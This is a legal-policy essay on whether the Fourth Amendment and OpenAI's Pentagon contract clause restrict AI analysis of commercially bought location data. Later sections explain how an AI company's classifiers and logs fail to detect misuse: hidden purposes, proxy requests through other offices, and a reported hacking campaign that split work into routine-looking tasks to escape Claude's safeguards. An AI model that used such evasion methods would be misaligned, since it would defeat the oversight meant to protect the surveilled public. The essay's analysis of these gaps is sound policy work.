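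Before *Chatrie*, drivers who challenged license plate cameras generally lost. Techdirt's *Federal Court Says Three Hits From Flock ALPR Cameras Isn't Enough* describes a ruling that three photographs of a suspect's car in 30 days did not capture the whole of his movements. Two drivers in Norfolk, Virginia, then challenged the city's 176 cameras. Their lawyers at the Institute for Justice (2025), a libertarian law firm, argued that a search occurs when technology enables inferences from the whole of someone's movements. In *Schmidt v. City of Norfolk* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia ruled for the city in January, agreeing with an earlier decision that courts must not speculate about what the cameras may do in future.

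In October, after *Chatrie*, Judge Sara Hill ruled the other way in Oklahoma. According to the R Street Institute's *Every Car, Everywhere, All at Once* (2026), Flock's network had recorded a woman's car more than 50 times in a month, which let a sheriff's deputy trace her from Missouri towards California and back. A later search of the car turned up 91 pounds of methamphetamine. Hill threw out the evidence, distinguishing between seeing one plate at one moment and compiling a record of someone's past travel, which is in effect the mosaic theory. Smalley (2026) reports in *Oklahoma judge's Flock ruling shows the power of Supreme Court's digital evidence* that Hill cited *Chatrie* repeatedly, but that the ruling does not bind other courts.

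Legal commentators disagree about whether challenges to Flock cameras will succeed. Tokson (2026), in *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use*, thinks recent cases indicate that the cameras are unconstitutional, while Reason's *Despite a notable victory in Oklahoma, legal challenges to Flock cameras still* (2026) considers such challenges unlikely to succeed. Either way, a court that allows three sightings but forbids fifty will have to decide how to treat numbers in between, such as twenty.

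*Chatrie* also kept part of the theory in a different form. The *Maynard* court looked at how much the police had collected. Kagan was concerned with how much they *could* look at, because the government could pick any two hours from a "virtual panopticon", after Bentham's prison whose inmates are always visible. On that reasoning, a small request can be a search because it draws on a large file. This would fit the naval office, which holds a month of everyone's movements and needs only a few hours of one woman's. But the office already has its file, whereas the police in *Chatrie* had to get their data from Google.

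### Is it a search to analyse data the government already holds?

Advocates who argue that aggregation is a search often cite *Kyllo v. United States* (2001). Police pointed a thermal imager at Danny Kyllo's house, saw that part of it was unusually warm, and concluded that he was growing marijuana under lamps. The dissenters said the officers had merely drawn inferences from heat on the outside walls. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the majority, rejected the idea that "inference insulates a search". In *Carpenter*, the government argued that the cell-site records were too imprecise to place the defendant at the robberies without further deduction. Roberts quoted Scalia's phrase in reply and noted that the government could combine the records with other information to deduce a detailed log of Carpenter's movements.

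In neither case did the Court treat the inference itself as the search. The government had first acquired something new, a heat reading in Kyllo and phone records in Carpenter, and the Court refused to excuse the acquisition just because the government had to draw inferences from it. Scalia added in a Kyllo footnote that if the dissenters meant only that an inference is not a search, the majority agreed. An agency that runs a model over a lawfully acquired file could cite that footnote to argue that its analysis is not a search.

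Other cases favor the person whose data the government holds, because they treat examining a thing as separate from having it. In *Walter v. United States* (1980), boxes of film went to the wrong company, whose employees opened them and called the FBI. Agents then watched the films without a warrant. The Court held that this was a search, although the FBI had obtained the boxes lawfully. Until the agents used a projector, they could only guess what was on the films. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Court treated the chemical analysis of a worker's urine sample as a further invasion of privacy, beyond collecting it. In *Riley v. California* (2014), it required police to get a warrant before looking through a phone they had lawfully taken from someone they arrested.

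In *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), employees of a delivery company opened a damaged parcel, found white powder and called federal agents, who inspected the parcel again and tested a trace of the powder. The Court held that the inspection was not a search because it repeated what the employees had already done, and that the test was not a search because it could reveal only whether the powder was cocaine. A model that reads a person's records can reveal much more, so *Jacobsen* offers little support for an agency that uses one.

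In *Johnson v. Quander* (2006), the D.C. Circuit held that the government does not conduct a new search each time it compares a lawfully obtained DNA profile with evidence from other crimes. This supports the view that analyzing lawfully collected data is not a search. A purchased dataset is more like that profile than like an unsearched phone or an unwatched film, because analysts can already read every row. But a DNA comparison shows only whether two profiles match, while an AI model can use a purchased dataset to infer where a woman sleeps and which clinic she visits.

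Kerr argued in his brief that whether a scan is a search depends on what it reveals, not how much data it passes through, just as a drug dog that walks past a bag without reacting has not searched it. By this reasoning, Google did not search 500 million accounts when it checked which phones were near the credit union. In the naval case, the Fourth Amendment would then protect at most the owners of the eleven phones that the model reported, and not the thousands of other people whose records it read.

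But Kerr's argument depends on the filter being "dumb", meaning that it checks for a match and produces no other information. A model that works out where every phone spends the night to find the unusual ones has drawn a conclusion about every owner. Those conclusions may remain in its stored reasoning. Kerr's comparison fits a search for one fixed location much better than it fits this kind of analysis.

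Gorsuch's approach in *Chatrie* would make it easier to treat analysis itself as a search. He used an old dictionary definition of searching as looking through something "for the purpose of finding something", and counted the police's own examination of Google's data as a search in addition to Google's scan. By that definition, an analyst who runs a model on a file is plainly searching it. Anyone challenging the search would still have to show that the file was their property. That was plausible for a diary-like record that Chatrie could edit and delete, but it would be difficult for a data broker's list. The majority held that the police conducted a search when they gained access to the data, and did not discuss whether examining it afterwards would be a separate search.

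In the closest appeals court decisions, the Fourth Circuit treated access to Baltimore's stored images as a search, and the Second Circuit said much the same about queries of stored messages in *Hasbajrami*. Both cases, like the naval office's file, involved a vast store of data about people whom nobody had reason to suspect when the government gathered it. The Supreme Court has not adopted this view, and the *Kyllo* footnote points against it. A court could avoid the footnote by treating the opening of the file, not the inference, as the search, but it would then have to explain why the lawful acquisition of the file did not already cover opening it.

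### Does the officer's purpose matter?

In most Fourth Amendment cases, motive is irrelevant. In *Whren v. United States* (1996), plainclothes drug officers in Washington stopped a truck for a traffic offence and found crack cocaine. The defendants said the traffic offence was a pretext. The Court unanimously held the stop lawful, whatever the officers' motive, because they had probable cause to believe the driver had committed a traffic offence. *Ashcroft v. al-Kidd* (2011) applied the same approach to national security. The FBI had arrested Abdullah al-Kidd, an American citizen, under a warrant for witnesses in a terrorism case, and never called him to testify. He alleged that the government wanted to hold him as a suspect without evidence. The Court held that a bad motive could not make an objectively justified arrest unconstitutional.

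This both helps and hurts the woman near the base. An office cannot defend a search by saying it meant no harm, so the Amendment avoids the weakness of an intent-based ban. But she cannot win by proving harmful intent if the search was otherwise justified. Lopez (2026), in *After Chatrie, the Real Fight Over Digital Privacy Is Just Beginning*, points out that judges cannot consider an officer's discriminatory motive when they decide whether a search was reasonable. The Constitution deals with discrimination separately, through its guarantee of equal protection.

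The main exception is for "special needs" searches, which the government conducts for reasons other than ordinary law enforcement, often without a warrant or individual suspicion. Courts do examine purpose in these cases, but they look at the purpose of the programme rather than the motives of a particular officer. The Court had allowed roadblocks to catch drunk drivers, but in *City of Indianapolis v. Edmond* (2000) it struck down roadblocks to look for drugs because their primary purpose was general crime control. In *Ferguson v. City of Charleston* (2001), a public hospital tested pregnant patients' urine for cocaine and passed the results to the police. The hospital said its ultimate aim was to get the women into treatment, but the Court held that the exception did not apply because the immediate aim was to produce evidence for the police.

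*Ferguson* resembles the criminal law rule that people intend the means they choose as well as their ends. Under a similar test, a naval office that built files on local residents could not describe its purpose as "protecting the base". But an intelligence purpose can also make a search easier to justify. In 2008, the court that hears appeals from the FISA Court relied on the special-needs cases when it held that foreign intelligence collection aimed at people abroad needs no warrant. If the naval office's analysis is a search, a judge may find it reasonable because the office was looking for spies.

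Some intent is still necessary, but not much. In *Brower v. County of Inyo* (1989), a case about a driver who died at a police roadblock, the Court said a seizure requires the government to stop someone by means it applied intentionally. If courts required the same for searches, an office would have to intend to examine the file, but not to profile anyone. That would cover case D, where the office deliberately sorts everyone's phone trails. It might not cover case E, where an agent tidying a supplier database names a private person though no one asked it to look for people.

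### What the Amendment adds to the contract

The Fourth Amendment adds the most protection when an agency demands location data from a phone or technology company. After *Chatrie*, such a demand is a search even if it covers only two hours and the analyst isn't looking for a particular American. This seems to hold even if the records carry no names. The majority treated all three steps of the geofence process as parts of one search process, although the government had argued that the early steps were not searches because the data was anonymous. This matters for case D because, under the contract, the department could still argue that location records without names are not "identifiable". The Amendment also protects some people who are not U.S. persons.

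The Fourth Amendment adds much less once the data is in the government's hands, which is where the disputed clause matters most. *Chatrie* did not consider what happens when an agency buys records instead of demanding them, and no Supreme Court ruling establishes that a new analysis of old data is a new search. In case C, where a summary of a foreigner's messages also profiles the Americans who wrote to him, the answer could depend on which court hears it. The contract's reference to the Fourth Amendment doesn't settle these questions.

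Even a clear violation may have few consequences. Courts enforce the Amendment mainly by excluding evidence from criminal trials, but they often admit it if officers acted in good faith. Carpenter's conviction stood even though he won in the Supreme Court, and Lopez expects the same for Chatrie. People whom the government never prosecutes usually don't learn that anyone analysed their records, so they can't challenge the analysis. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed a lawsuit against Section 702 because the plaintiffs could not show that the government had collected their messages or was certain to.

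A company can object to a warrant without waiting for a defendant to challenge it. Google required warrants for Location History before any court had told police they needed one, and it objected to about 3,000 judge-signed warrants that it considered too broad. In 2,500 of those cases, according to Lopez, the police did not pursue the request. Because Google held the data and could see how much each warrant covered, it could object without proving what any officer intended.

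## May the government buy data it could not demand without a warrant?

Google could object to warrants for its users' locations because the police had to get them from Google. An agency that buys similar records from a data broker avoids that obstacle, since a broker has little reason to refuse a sale. The critics' third premise, that background law does not stop an agency from building profiles out of data it holds, depends heavily on whether such purchases are lawful.

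### How a phone's location reaches an agency

The fullest official description of the market is ODNI (2022), a report that a panel of outside advisers wrote for the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Some apps contain a *software development kit*, a package of another company's code that collects information from the phone and sends it to that company. Advertising is another source. When someone opens a page or app with advertising space, a computerised auction called *real-time bidding* sells the space in a fraction of a second. The auction sends advertisers details of the device, often including its location, so that they can decide what to bid. Companies that lose the auction may still keep the details.

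Brokers merge these streams with public records, loyalty-card purchases and other data. LexisNexis advertised more than 84 billion records from over 10,000 sources. Most people never deal with a broker directly and don't know which ones hold their data.

In a March 2026 court brief supporting Anthropic, the ACLU and the Center for Democracy and Technology described two products that the US military has used. A company called X-Mode paid developers to put its code in their apps, then sold the location data it collected to military customers, including some from dating and Muslim prayer apps. Locate X let customers draw a shape on a map, see which phones had been inside it, and trace where else those phones had gone.

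The records usually come without names, but this offers little protection. The panel cited a test by the New York Times, which obtained 50 billion location points from the phones of more than 12 million Americans. Its journalists began identifying people within minutes, and they followed President Trump's movements through the phone of a member of his Secret Service detail.

### What agencies have bought

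The Defense Department admits that it buys commercial data but has not revealed how much. Most of what the public knows comes from journalists and Senator Wyden, who has pressed agencies for answers for years.

| When it became public | Buyer | Data |
|---|---|---|
| November 2020 | U.S. Special Operations Command | Phone locations from consumer apps |
| January 2021 | Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) | Phone locations worldwide, including in the United States |
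| From September 2022 | DIA, NSA, U.S. Cyber Command and two military investigative agencies | Records of internet traffic, which can show what people look at online |
| March 2026 | FBI | Americans' phone locations |

According to Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*, the internet-traffic database grows by more than 100 billion records a day, some of which include people's browsing histories and the contents of their communications.

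Wyden (2026) said in *FISA*, a Senate speech on 16 April, that the FBI's director, Kash Patel, had confirmed a few weeks earlier that the bureau bought location data. Techdirt's *FBI Tells Senate It’s Still Bypassing 4th Amendment By Purchasing Location Data* (2026) covered the admission on 27 March. Immigration agencies and the tax authorities have bought similar data.

DIA has given the most detail about what it does with its purchases. It pays another agency to buy phone location data, which arrives without labels showing which phones are in the United States. DIA sorts out the American locations and keeps them in a separate database. Staff may search that database only with approval from the agency's lawyers, its compliance office and its senior leaders. They had received approval five times in two and a half years. DIA set this strict rule itself and can change it.

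### How revealing the data are

ODNI declassified the panel's report in June 2023. The panel had no doubt that purchased data were useful. NSA analysts had used them to help trace servers behind a hacking tool, and relief planners can use them to see how people move after a natural disaster. Location records can also help an agency check that a Section 702 target is abroad.

But the panel thought the data market had made the rules outdated. When President Reagan issued Executive Order 12333 in 1981, "publicly available" information mostly meant sources such as newspapers and the phone book, and people could usually keep themselves out of both. By 2022 brokers were selling information about nearly everyone that an agency could once have obtained, if at all, only by investigating a particular person. The panel observed that the government could never have forced billions of people to carry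 tracking devices, but that smartphones had the same effect without government involvement. It warned that an agency could use this data to identify everyone who attended a protest, and that officials might use it to spy on romantic partners, as some had done with other intelligence.

The panel also found that the intelligence agencies did not know what data they were buying. A survey in early 2021 had failed to produce complete or reliable results, partly because agencies can receive data as part of a contract for another service or as a gift from another agency. This lack of knowledge makes a ban on "deliberate" use harder to apply, because an office can't intend to use records it doesn't know it has.

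### Why officials think they need no warrant

The government argues that *Carpenter*, which protected a suspect's phone location records, limits what the police can force a company to hand over, not what a company chooses to sell. DIA told Congress in January 2021 that it did not read the decision as requiring a warrant to buy or use commercial data for intelligence. The Pentagon's undersecretary for intelligence took the same view in December 2023.

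Federal statutes do not clearly bar the government from buying this data. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 restricts what phone and internet companies may give the government, but it does not cover data brokers. FISA regulates several kinds of surveillance but does not explicitly mention purchases.

The 2022 panel did not judge DIA's position, but it suggested legal theories that might support it. One is that the third-party doctrine still covers location data that differ from the phone company's records in *Carpenter*. *Chatrie* has badly weakened this theory by protecting records that people had chosen to create.

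Another theory is that the broker shares any rights in the data and can consent to the government seeing it. Courts allow one occupant of a house to let the police in while the other is away, partly because people who share a home accept that risk. But the court in *Chatrie* rejected a similar argument about risk, at least for phone locations. People also know whom they live with, whereas hardly anyone could name the brokers that hold their data.

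The panel's remaining serious theory is that intelligence work falls under the special-needs exception. *Chatrie* was a criminal case, so it does not rule this theory out. The theory would help DIA more than FBI agents investigating a robbery. Even if the exception applied, the government would have to show that the search was reasonable, which is harder when a file covers millions of people whom nobody suspects.

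The government's simplest and perhaps best argument is that anyone can buy this data. The Fourth Amendment does not protect what people knowingly expose to the public, and in *Kyllo* the Court limited its ruling to devices that the public did not generally use. If a broker will sell a month of phone location records to an advertiser or a foreign government, it seems odd to forbid only American agencies to buy them. The weak point is whether people expose this data knowingly, since a woman who checks the weather on her phone has not knowingly shown the public her visits to a clinic.

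In *Chatrie*, the Supreme Court wrote in one passage that police intrude on privacy when they "demand" location records, and in another that they conduct a search when they "acquire" them. Buying records is acquiring them but not demanding them, so each side can quote the opinion. The majority's reasoning seems to favour the broader word, "acquire", because people's expectation of privacy in their movements does not depend on whether an agency paid for the records. But the government could cite *Jacobsen*, the damaged-parcel case, and argue that a broker, like the delivery company, hands over something it has already opened.

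Criminal Legal News' *Surveillance for Sale* (2026) reported after *Chatrie* that courts had still not squarely decided whether buying location data is constitutionally the same as compelling a company to produce it. Some reactions to the ruling obscured this. CyberScoop quotes the Center for Democracy and Technology saying that the Court had "slammed that door shut" on police who treated phone trails as theirs to take. Don Bell of The Constitution Project, an advocacy group, thought Congress still needed to ban purchases without a warrant. Bell's view is safer, because a person can't easily challenge a sale that neither the broker nor the agency has to disclose.

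### The rules that agencies follow

Executive Order 12333 requires each intelligence agency's procedures to allow it to collect, keep and share publicly available information about Americans. The Defense Department's 2016 intelligence manual defines "publicly available" to include anything the public can get by subscription or purchase, so a month of phone location records qualifies if the public can buy them.

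The manual treats information as collected once an intelligence office receives it, even if the office does not keep it. An agency can therefore no longer claim that it has not collected purchased data until somebody searches it. But an office may intentionally collect publicly available information about Americans if it reasonably believes that it needs the information for an authorised mission. The requirement to collect no more than is reasonably necessary applies only to information that is not publicly available. If a purchase contains a large amount of information about Americans, or especially sensitive information, a senior official must decide whether to approve it and whether to add safeguards.

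To protect privacy, agencies must use the least intrusive means of collection. But the procedures generally class publicly available information as the least intrusive kind, and the panel concluded that the rules essentially encourage agencies to buy data. An office that wants to know about one suspect may therefore find it easier to buy a file on a million people than to investigate that suspect.

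The ACLU and the Center for Democracy and Technology doubt that the manual's necessity test applies to most bulk purchases. The department may not regard buying a worldwide dataset as "intentional" collection of Americans' information, even though it knows the dataset includes them. If so, the manual has the same weakness as OpenAI's clause.

The test also depends on what the government counts as a mission. The panel read the rules as forbidding intelligence collection for domestic political purposes. But during the Vietnam War, an Army intelligence programme kept files on at least 100,000 Americans and infiltrated civil rights and anti-war groups. Just Security argues that the Trump administration's recent terrorism designations of foreign groups could let agencies treat Americans with some link to those groups as subjects of foreign intelligence.

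### The 2024 framework and the 2026 memorandum

Since May 2024 the intelligence agencies have had common rules for purchased data, now set out in ODNI's *Intelligence Community Policy Framework for Commercially Available Information*. Its main requirements apply only to "sensitive" data. A purchased dataset is sensitive if the agency expects it to contain a "substantial" volume of information that identifies Americans. It is also sensitive if it contains more than a minimal amount of data about matters such as their religion, politics or health, or data that reveal a pattern of life.

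The framework's definition of identifying information supports the broad reading of "identifiable" in OpenAI's clause. The definition covers information even if an analyst would have to match it with other records to find the person. ODNI gives the example of a phone's location over an extended period. The published clause does not cite the framework, but OpenAI could use it to show how the government understands such terms.

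Before buying sensitive data, an agency must assess its need, its legal authority and the risks to privacy, and the head of the agency or a delegate must approve the purchase. The agency then decides whether it needs extra safeguards and picks them from a list of suggestions. One suggestion is to require a written justification and a senior leader's approval for searches "intended to return known U.S. person information" or "reasonably likely to return a substantial volume" of it. The second test does not depend on the analyst's intent, so it could cover case D, in which a model sorts everyone's phone trails near a base. But an agency could choose extra staff training instead.

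Just Security criticizes the framework for not listing location tracking as a sensitive category and for letting each agency decide what is "substantial" or what shows a "pattern of life". The criticism about location is slightly unfair, given ODNI's example, but that example concerns an "extended period", which looks dated now that the Supreme Court has protected two hours of movements. The criticism about discretion is right. The military services write their own versions of the rules, often as temporary memoranda. The U.S. Air Force's *Headquarters Air Force Guidance Memorandum Establishing Proper Use of Commercially Available Information* (2025) reissued guidance from the year before. U.S. Space Force (2026) warned its units of "unintentional exposure" of Americans' information in a memorandum that lasts at most one year.

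The framework also covers only the intelligence agencies. Other parts of the Defense Department may buy and use commercial data for their own missions. If OpenAI's deal excludes the intelligence agencies, as the company says, many of the people who can use its models may work in offices that the framework doesn't cover.

Rules written specifically for AI have become less detailed. On 5 June 2026 the Trump administration issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which rescinded President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security and its accompanying framework. The new memorandum requires agencies to use AI in ways consistent with Americans' civil liberties and privacy law, but gives no details on how. It promised a framework of safeguards for September 2026. That framework had not yet appeared when Just Security published its analysis that summer.

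### Bills to require a warrant

In 2024 the House passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have stopped federal agencies from buying certain sensitive data they would otherwise need a warrant to get. The Senate did not take it up. In 2026 supporters tied the idea to the renewal of Section 702. The Washington Times (2026) described two main Senate bills in May. The SAFE Act, by Republican Mike Lee and Democrat Richard Durbin, would end warrantless purchases like those the FBI makes. A broader bill by Lee and Wyden would require warrants for location data, browsing history, records of AI chatbot conversations, and data from cars. House members introduced versions of both.

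The purchase bills were still pending in the summer. Any that have not passed when the new Congress begins in January will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

Officials have argued mostly about warrants for searching Section 702 data, but some of their objections also apply to purchases. The FBI says a warrant rule would amount to a ban on searches, because agents would often lack probable cause or the time to apply. A warrant rule would indeed ban bulk purchases, since nobody could show probable cause against everyone in a file of a million phones, and supporters of the bills would say that is their aim. The intelligence agencies told the 2022 panel that losing access to purchased data would put them at a significant disadvantage against foreign rivals, who can buy the same records. That is a good argument for letting agencies hold some commercial data, but a weaker one for letting them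 search it for information about Americans without a judge's approval.

Representative Jim Himes has worked on a compromise for Section 702 that Congress could adapt to purchased data. Analysts could search for an American but would need a FISA Court judge's permission to read the results. The government would have to show that the search was likely to return foreign intelligence, which is easier than showing probable cause. Himes estimated that the court would receive about 3,500 requests a year if half of the FBI's searches returned something. The adapted rule could produce many more, because phone location data covers most people an analyst might look up.

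### What the AI clause adds, and what "deliberate" takes away

OpenAI's amended clause goes further than any of these rules in one respect. It forbids "deliberate" tracking of Americans through purchased data, with no exception for an authorised mission, and it applies to Defense Department offices outside the intelligence agencies. In case A, the department's own rules might let an analyst request a profile of a named American from purchased records, but the contract would forbid it.

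This protection has to come from the clause itself, because the Pentagon and OpenAI disagree about whether the law already provides it. Asked on X whether the Pentagon could gather or analyse commercial data at scale, Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's national security chief, replied that it had "no legal authority to do this". If she had been right, the promise to obey the law would have been enough. The Intercept called her answer false, pointing to the 2022 report, and Wyden told the site that the Pentagon had bought and analysed such data for years.

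DIA's purchases show how much the word "deliberate" excludes from the clause. DIA buys data on phones worldwide, and the file can contain Americans even if nobody at the agency is interested in them. The clause would most clearly apply to a search of the separate American database for a particular person, which already needs approval from lawyers and senior leaders. It would apply much less clearly if an office ran a model over an unsorted worldwide file to look for foreign agents and also got back profiles of Americans. The ACLU and the Center for Democracy and Technology call the presence of Americans' data in such files "entirely foreseeable and expected", which would matter under a knowledge standard but not under a purpose standard.

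DIA's method weakens the excuse that saved the NSA in 2011, because an office that can separate phones in the United States from phones elsewhere can't easily claim it had no way to recognise domestic data.

Purchased data also seem to have been a main reason Anthropic's talks with the Pentagon failed. In *Pentagon feud with Anthropic shines light on AI’s role in mass surveillance*, Bang and Gallagher cite a New York Times report that Anthropic was willing to let the NSA use its technology on classified material collected under FISA. The company would not let the department use it to collect and analyse commercial bulk data on Americans. This does not prove that the department planned such a project, since it was also refusing on principle to let a vendor restrict lawful uses.

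Wyden then asked Anthropic and three of its rivals whether they prohibit government customers from analysing commercial data such as location and browsing records. In his April speech he said that none of the companies had denied that agencies could use their products to analyse information on Americans from bulk surveillance.

Days after rejecting Anthropic's terms, the department accepted a clause from OpenAI that explicitly mentions commercially acquired data. It may have accepted the clause because of the word "deliberate", which would let it keep analysing bulk files as long as it was not targeting the Americans in them. The published sentence is compatible with that reading, but the department has not explained why it accepted one company's limit and not the other's.

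## Can an AI company detect and stop a breach?

Americans whose records are in a purchased file can't enforce OpenAI's clause because they aren't parties to the contract, and most will never learn that anyone ran a model over their data. That leaves OpenAI to hold the department to its promise. To do so, it needs to see how analysts use the model, prove that a particular use breaks the ban, and have a remedy whose consequences it can accept.

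### What OpenAI can see

Anthropic could see very little of what its military customers did. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can sometimes intervene when they detect harmful activity, but the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the monitor in the national security version cannot affect the model's behaviour. The Intercept reports that when Bloomberg News asked Amodei whether the company's tools had played a part in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he didn't know.

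OpenAI negotiated a better position to detect and stop a breach. Fortune (2026) reported that Altman told staff, hours before announcing the deal on 27 February, that the government was willing to let the company build its own safety stack. OpenAI says it runs the model in the cloud, not on military devices, won't supply versions with the "guardrails off", and can "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines.

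| Control | What it could let OpenAI do | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud-only deployment | Record prompts and answers, change the model, cut off access | What users do with an answer once they have it |
| Classifiers | Flag or block text that looks like a forbidden use | Anything the text does not reveal |
| Training the model to refuse | Stop some requests on the spot | Requests that look harmless |
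| Cleared engineers and researchers | Watch some projects at first hand and ask questions | Projects they don't work on |

OpenAI's engineers may be less of a check than they seem. Under the February contract, they are embedded with the military, including in combatant commands, to help government staff set up and use the system. They might notice a troubling project, but only if the people running it had asked for help. OpenAI also promises to keep cleared safety researchers "in the loop" but doesn't explain what they review. The contract's redacted oversight section may give both groups wider duties.

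Even a complete record of prompts and answers would leave gaps, such as where the data came from. A file of phone locations is a list of codes, times and coordinates, and it looks the same whether the department bought it, intercepted it or obtained it with a warrant. OpenAI would learn the origin only if somebody mentioned it.

OpenAI may also not see how the answer is used. If the analyst in case D exported one group of nameless phone trails and matched them with property records in another program, OpenAI's logs would show only the sorting.

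The logs also may not show who a request was made for. Laperruque asks whether the intelligence agencies excluded from the deal could have another Pentagon office run a task for them, and what happens in a joint task force that includes their staff. If another office submitted a request on the NSA's behalf, it would look like any of that office's other requests.

### Purpose is harder to classify than function

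The largest gap in what an AI company can see is the user's reason for asking, and an intent-based ban depends on that reason. Suppose three analysts upload the same month of phone records and ask, in the same words, where every phone spends the night. The first is looking for foreign agents, the second wants to find workers who are organising a union, and the third is planning an evacuation and needs to know how many people sleep on each street.

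A classifier that reads only the text must treat all three requests alike. If one such request in fifty has a forbidden purpose, the classifier is most accurate when it allows them all. It would then be right 98 per cent of the time but catch nobody. Other clues can help, such as the user's earlier prompts or the office they work for, but a user can hide a purpose by leaving it out or giving a false one.

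The model's behavior is easier to observe. A classifier can detect an answer that attaches a home address to an individual phone, regardless of why the user asked. If the company blocked such answers, the evacuation planner could still get a count for each street. The classifier couldn't identify which phones belong to U.S. persons, but it could use location as a rough substitute and block home addresses for any phone in the United States. That would protect foreign students, whom the clause leaves out, but not Americans in Berlin.

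Both kinds of classifier would create work for the cleared staff. Suppose the department's users send a million prompts a day and 20 of them break the ban. A classifier that catches 90 per cent of the breaches and wrongly flags one harmless prompt in a thousand would raise about 1,018 alerts a day, 18 of them real. Under an intent-based ban, a reviewer would have to find out each user's purpose, probably by asking the office that the ban is supposed to restrain. Under a rule about home addresses, the reviewer could usually tell whether the rule was broken by reading the AI's answer.

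### What companies have caught so far

AI companies publish reports on the misuse they detect. In February 2025 OpenAI announced that it had banned a group of accounts, probably run from China, whose users had asked ChatGPT to debug code and write sales material for a surveillance tool meant to monitor social media for posts about protests in Western countries. OpenAI detected the users because they described what they were building. It could not observe the tool in use because the tool appeared to run at least partly on another company's model.

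In November 2025 Anthropic described a hacking campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers used Claude against about thirty organisations and got into a few. They split the campaign into tasks that looked like routine technical work. Anthropic worked out the whole operation by investigating a pattern of suspicious activity for ten days.

These cases show that a company can sometimes recognise a harmful project even when each part looks harmless. But the reports include only what the companies caught, so they don't show how much went unnoticed. The companies could also examine the accounts, ban them, tell the authorities and publish what they found. OpenAI may not be able to take the last two steps when the suspect is the Defense Department and the prompts are secret.

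### Who would have to prove it?

In a contract dispute, the side that alleges a breach normally has to prove that the breach more likely than not occurred. This would still apply if OpenAI cut off access first and waited for the department to sue, because OpenAI would then have to justify its decision by proving that the department had broken the contract.

Because of the word "intentionally", OpenAI would have to prove both that the surveillance happened and that the department intended it. The presumption that officials act properly, which helped the NSA in 2011, would help the department too, and courts in contract cases have required clear and convincing evidence of bad faith. The department's lawyers would probably argue that an accusation of deliberate surveillance comes close to one of bad faith, though the two are not quite the same.

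The law professor Alan Rozenshtein, quoted in The Intercept (2026), thinks OpenAI and the department may understand the contract differently. He also thinks the company may know its red lines are "fake". If a court had to choose between two honest readings, OpenAI would need evidence about the negotiations, but it negotiated the first version in a few days.

Classification makes a breach harder to detect and stop. The best evidence would be prompts, answers and internal messages on classified networks. A cleared engineer who noticed something suspicious could not describe it to a colleague or lawyer who lacked clearance. The department might also rely on a legal opinion that OpenAI has never seen. Laperruque points out that the executive branch has never published its reasons for thinking that data purchases comply with the Fourth Amendment, although members of Congress have asked for years.

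Secrecy can also prevent courts from deciding a contract case. In *General Dynamics Corp. v. United States* (2011), the Navy had cancelled a contract for a stealth aircraft and wanted about $1.35 billion back. The contractors replied that the government had withheld knowledge they needed to build it. The courts could not examine that defence without exposing military secrets, so the Supreme Court left the Navy without its repayment and the contractors without the further sums they claimed.

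If a court handled OpenAI's clause in the same way, the result would favour whichever side had acted first. An office that had kept running the model would face no order to stop, but if OpenAI had already cut off access, it might face no order to pay. OpenAI could not count on the ruling, because it concerned one particular defence.

### Can a contractor simply walk away?

OpenAI says it could end the contract if the government broke the terms, "as with any contract". But Tillipman explains that under the ordinary procurement rules, a contractor that disagrees with the government must usually keep working and make a claim later. If the claim succeeds, the remedy is usually money.

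Money is a poor remedy because a forbidden search would do OpenAI little harm apart from damage to its reputation. The harm would fall on people such as the woman near the naval base, who has no contract to sue under. In Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026), Tillipman notes that OpenAI could not normally assert other people's Fourth Amendment rights in court. It could, however, treat a violation as a breach of its own agreement, so repeating existing law in the contract gives OpenAI a claim it would not normally have.

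The ordinary rules may not apply. The July 2025 prototype deals were "other transactions", a type of agreement outside the main procurement regulations, and the department's classified agreement with OpenAI seems to extend one of them. Under such an agreement, a company's right to terminate depends on what it negotiated, including how much notice it must give and whether the government gets a chance to fix the problem first. OpenAI has not published those terms.

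Even a generous right to terminate would be hard to use. Suppose OpenAI suspects a breach and is considering whether to cut off access. Let *B* be the value to the company of ending the breach, *D* the damages it would owe if a court disagreed, and *p* the chance that the court would agree. Termination is worth the risk only if *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*D*, so *p* must exceed *D*/(*B* + *D*). If the damages would be four times the benefit, OpenAI needs to be more than 80 per cent sure that the court would agree. Few lawyers would be that sure about a clause that doesn't define "surveillance" or "tracking".

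Termination also comes after the breach, and it takes the model away from everyone in the department, including users who did nothing wrong. The department might also refuse to accept termination. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that military commanders had come to depend on Claude so heavily that, if Anthropic told them to stop using it, the administration would use "government powers" to keep it until a replacement was ready.

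### What if the safety stack blocks something lawful?

OpenAI could avoid most of these problems by having its software refuse a request. The department might then object that the request was lawful, and the contract allows "all lawful purposes".

The published text permits lawful uses "consistent with applicable law, operational requirements, and well-established safety and oversight protocols". OpenAI could argue that its safety stack is one of those protocols. The department could reply that a classifier updated last week isn't "well-established", and that the same list includes the department's operational requirements. Washington Technology's article concludes that the answer depends on language that neither side has released.

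The department's general policy is unfavorable to OpenAI. Hegseth's January memo required "any lawful use" terms and directed the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Tillipman reads this as covering technical controls as well as contract terms. The General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, has proposed a clause that would prohibit AI systems from refusing work because of a vendor's discretionary policies.

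Altman told employees in March that they "do not get to make operational decisions". He hoped that OpenAI's models would be good enough for the government to keep working with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them". He also expected at least one rival, which he assumed would be xAI, to offer to do whatever the department wanted. If he is right, OpenAI will keep control of its safety stack as long as its models are better than a more compliant competitor's.

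### The "minimal refusal rates" document

In September 2026 The Intercept published evidence that the department had asked OpenAI for fewer refusals. In its lawsuit over the Pentagon's AI contracts, The Intercept had asked only for final, executed documents, and none of those it received was marked as a draft.

One was an updated version of OpenAI's prototype contract, numbered P00003. Its deliverables included testing and refining "OpenAI Mission Models", defined as models "designed for national security use cases" that "have minimal refusal rates". On 6 February, OpenAI and the government both signed a separate paper recording OpenAI's agreement to an expanded version with the same number.

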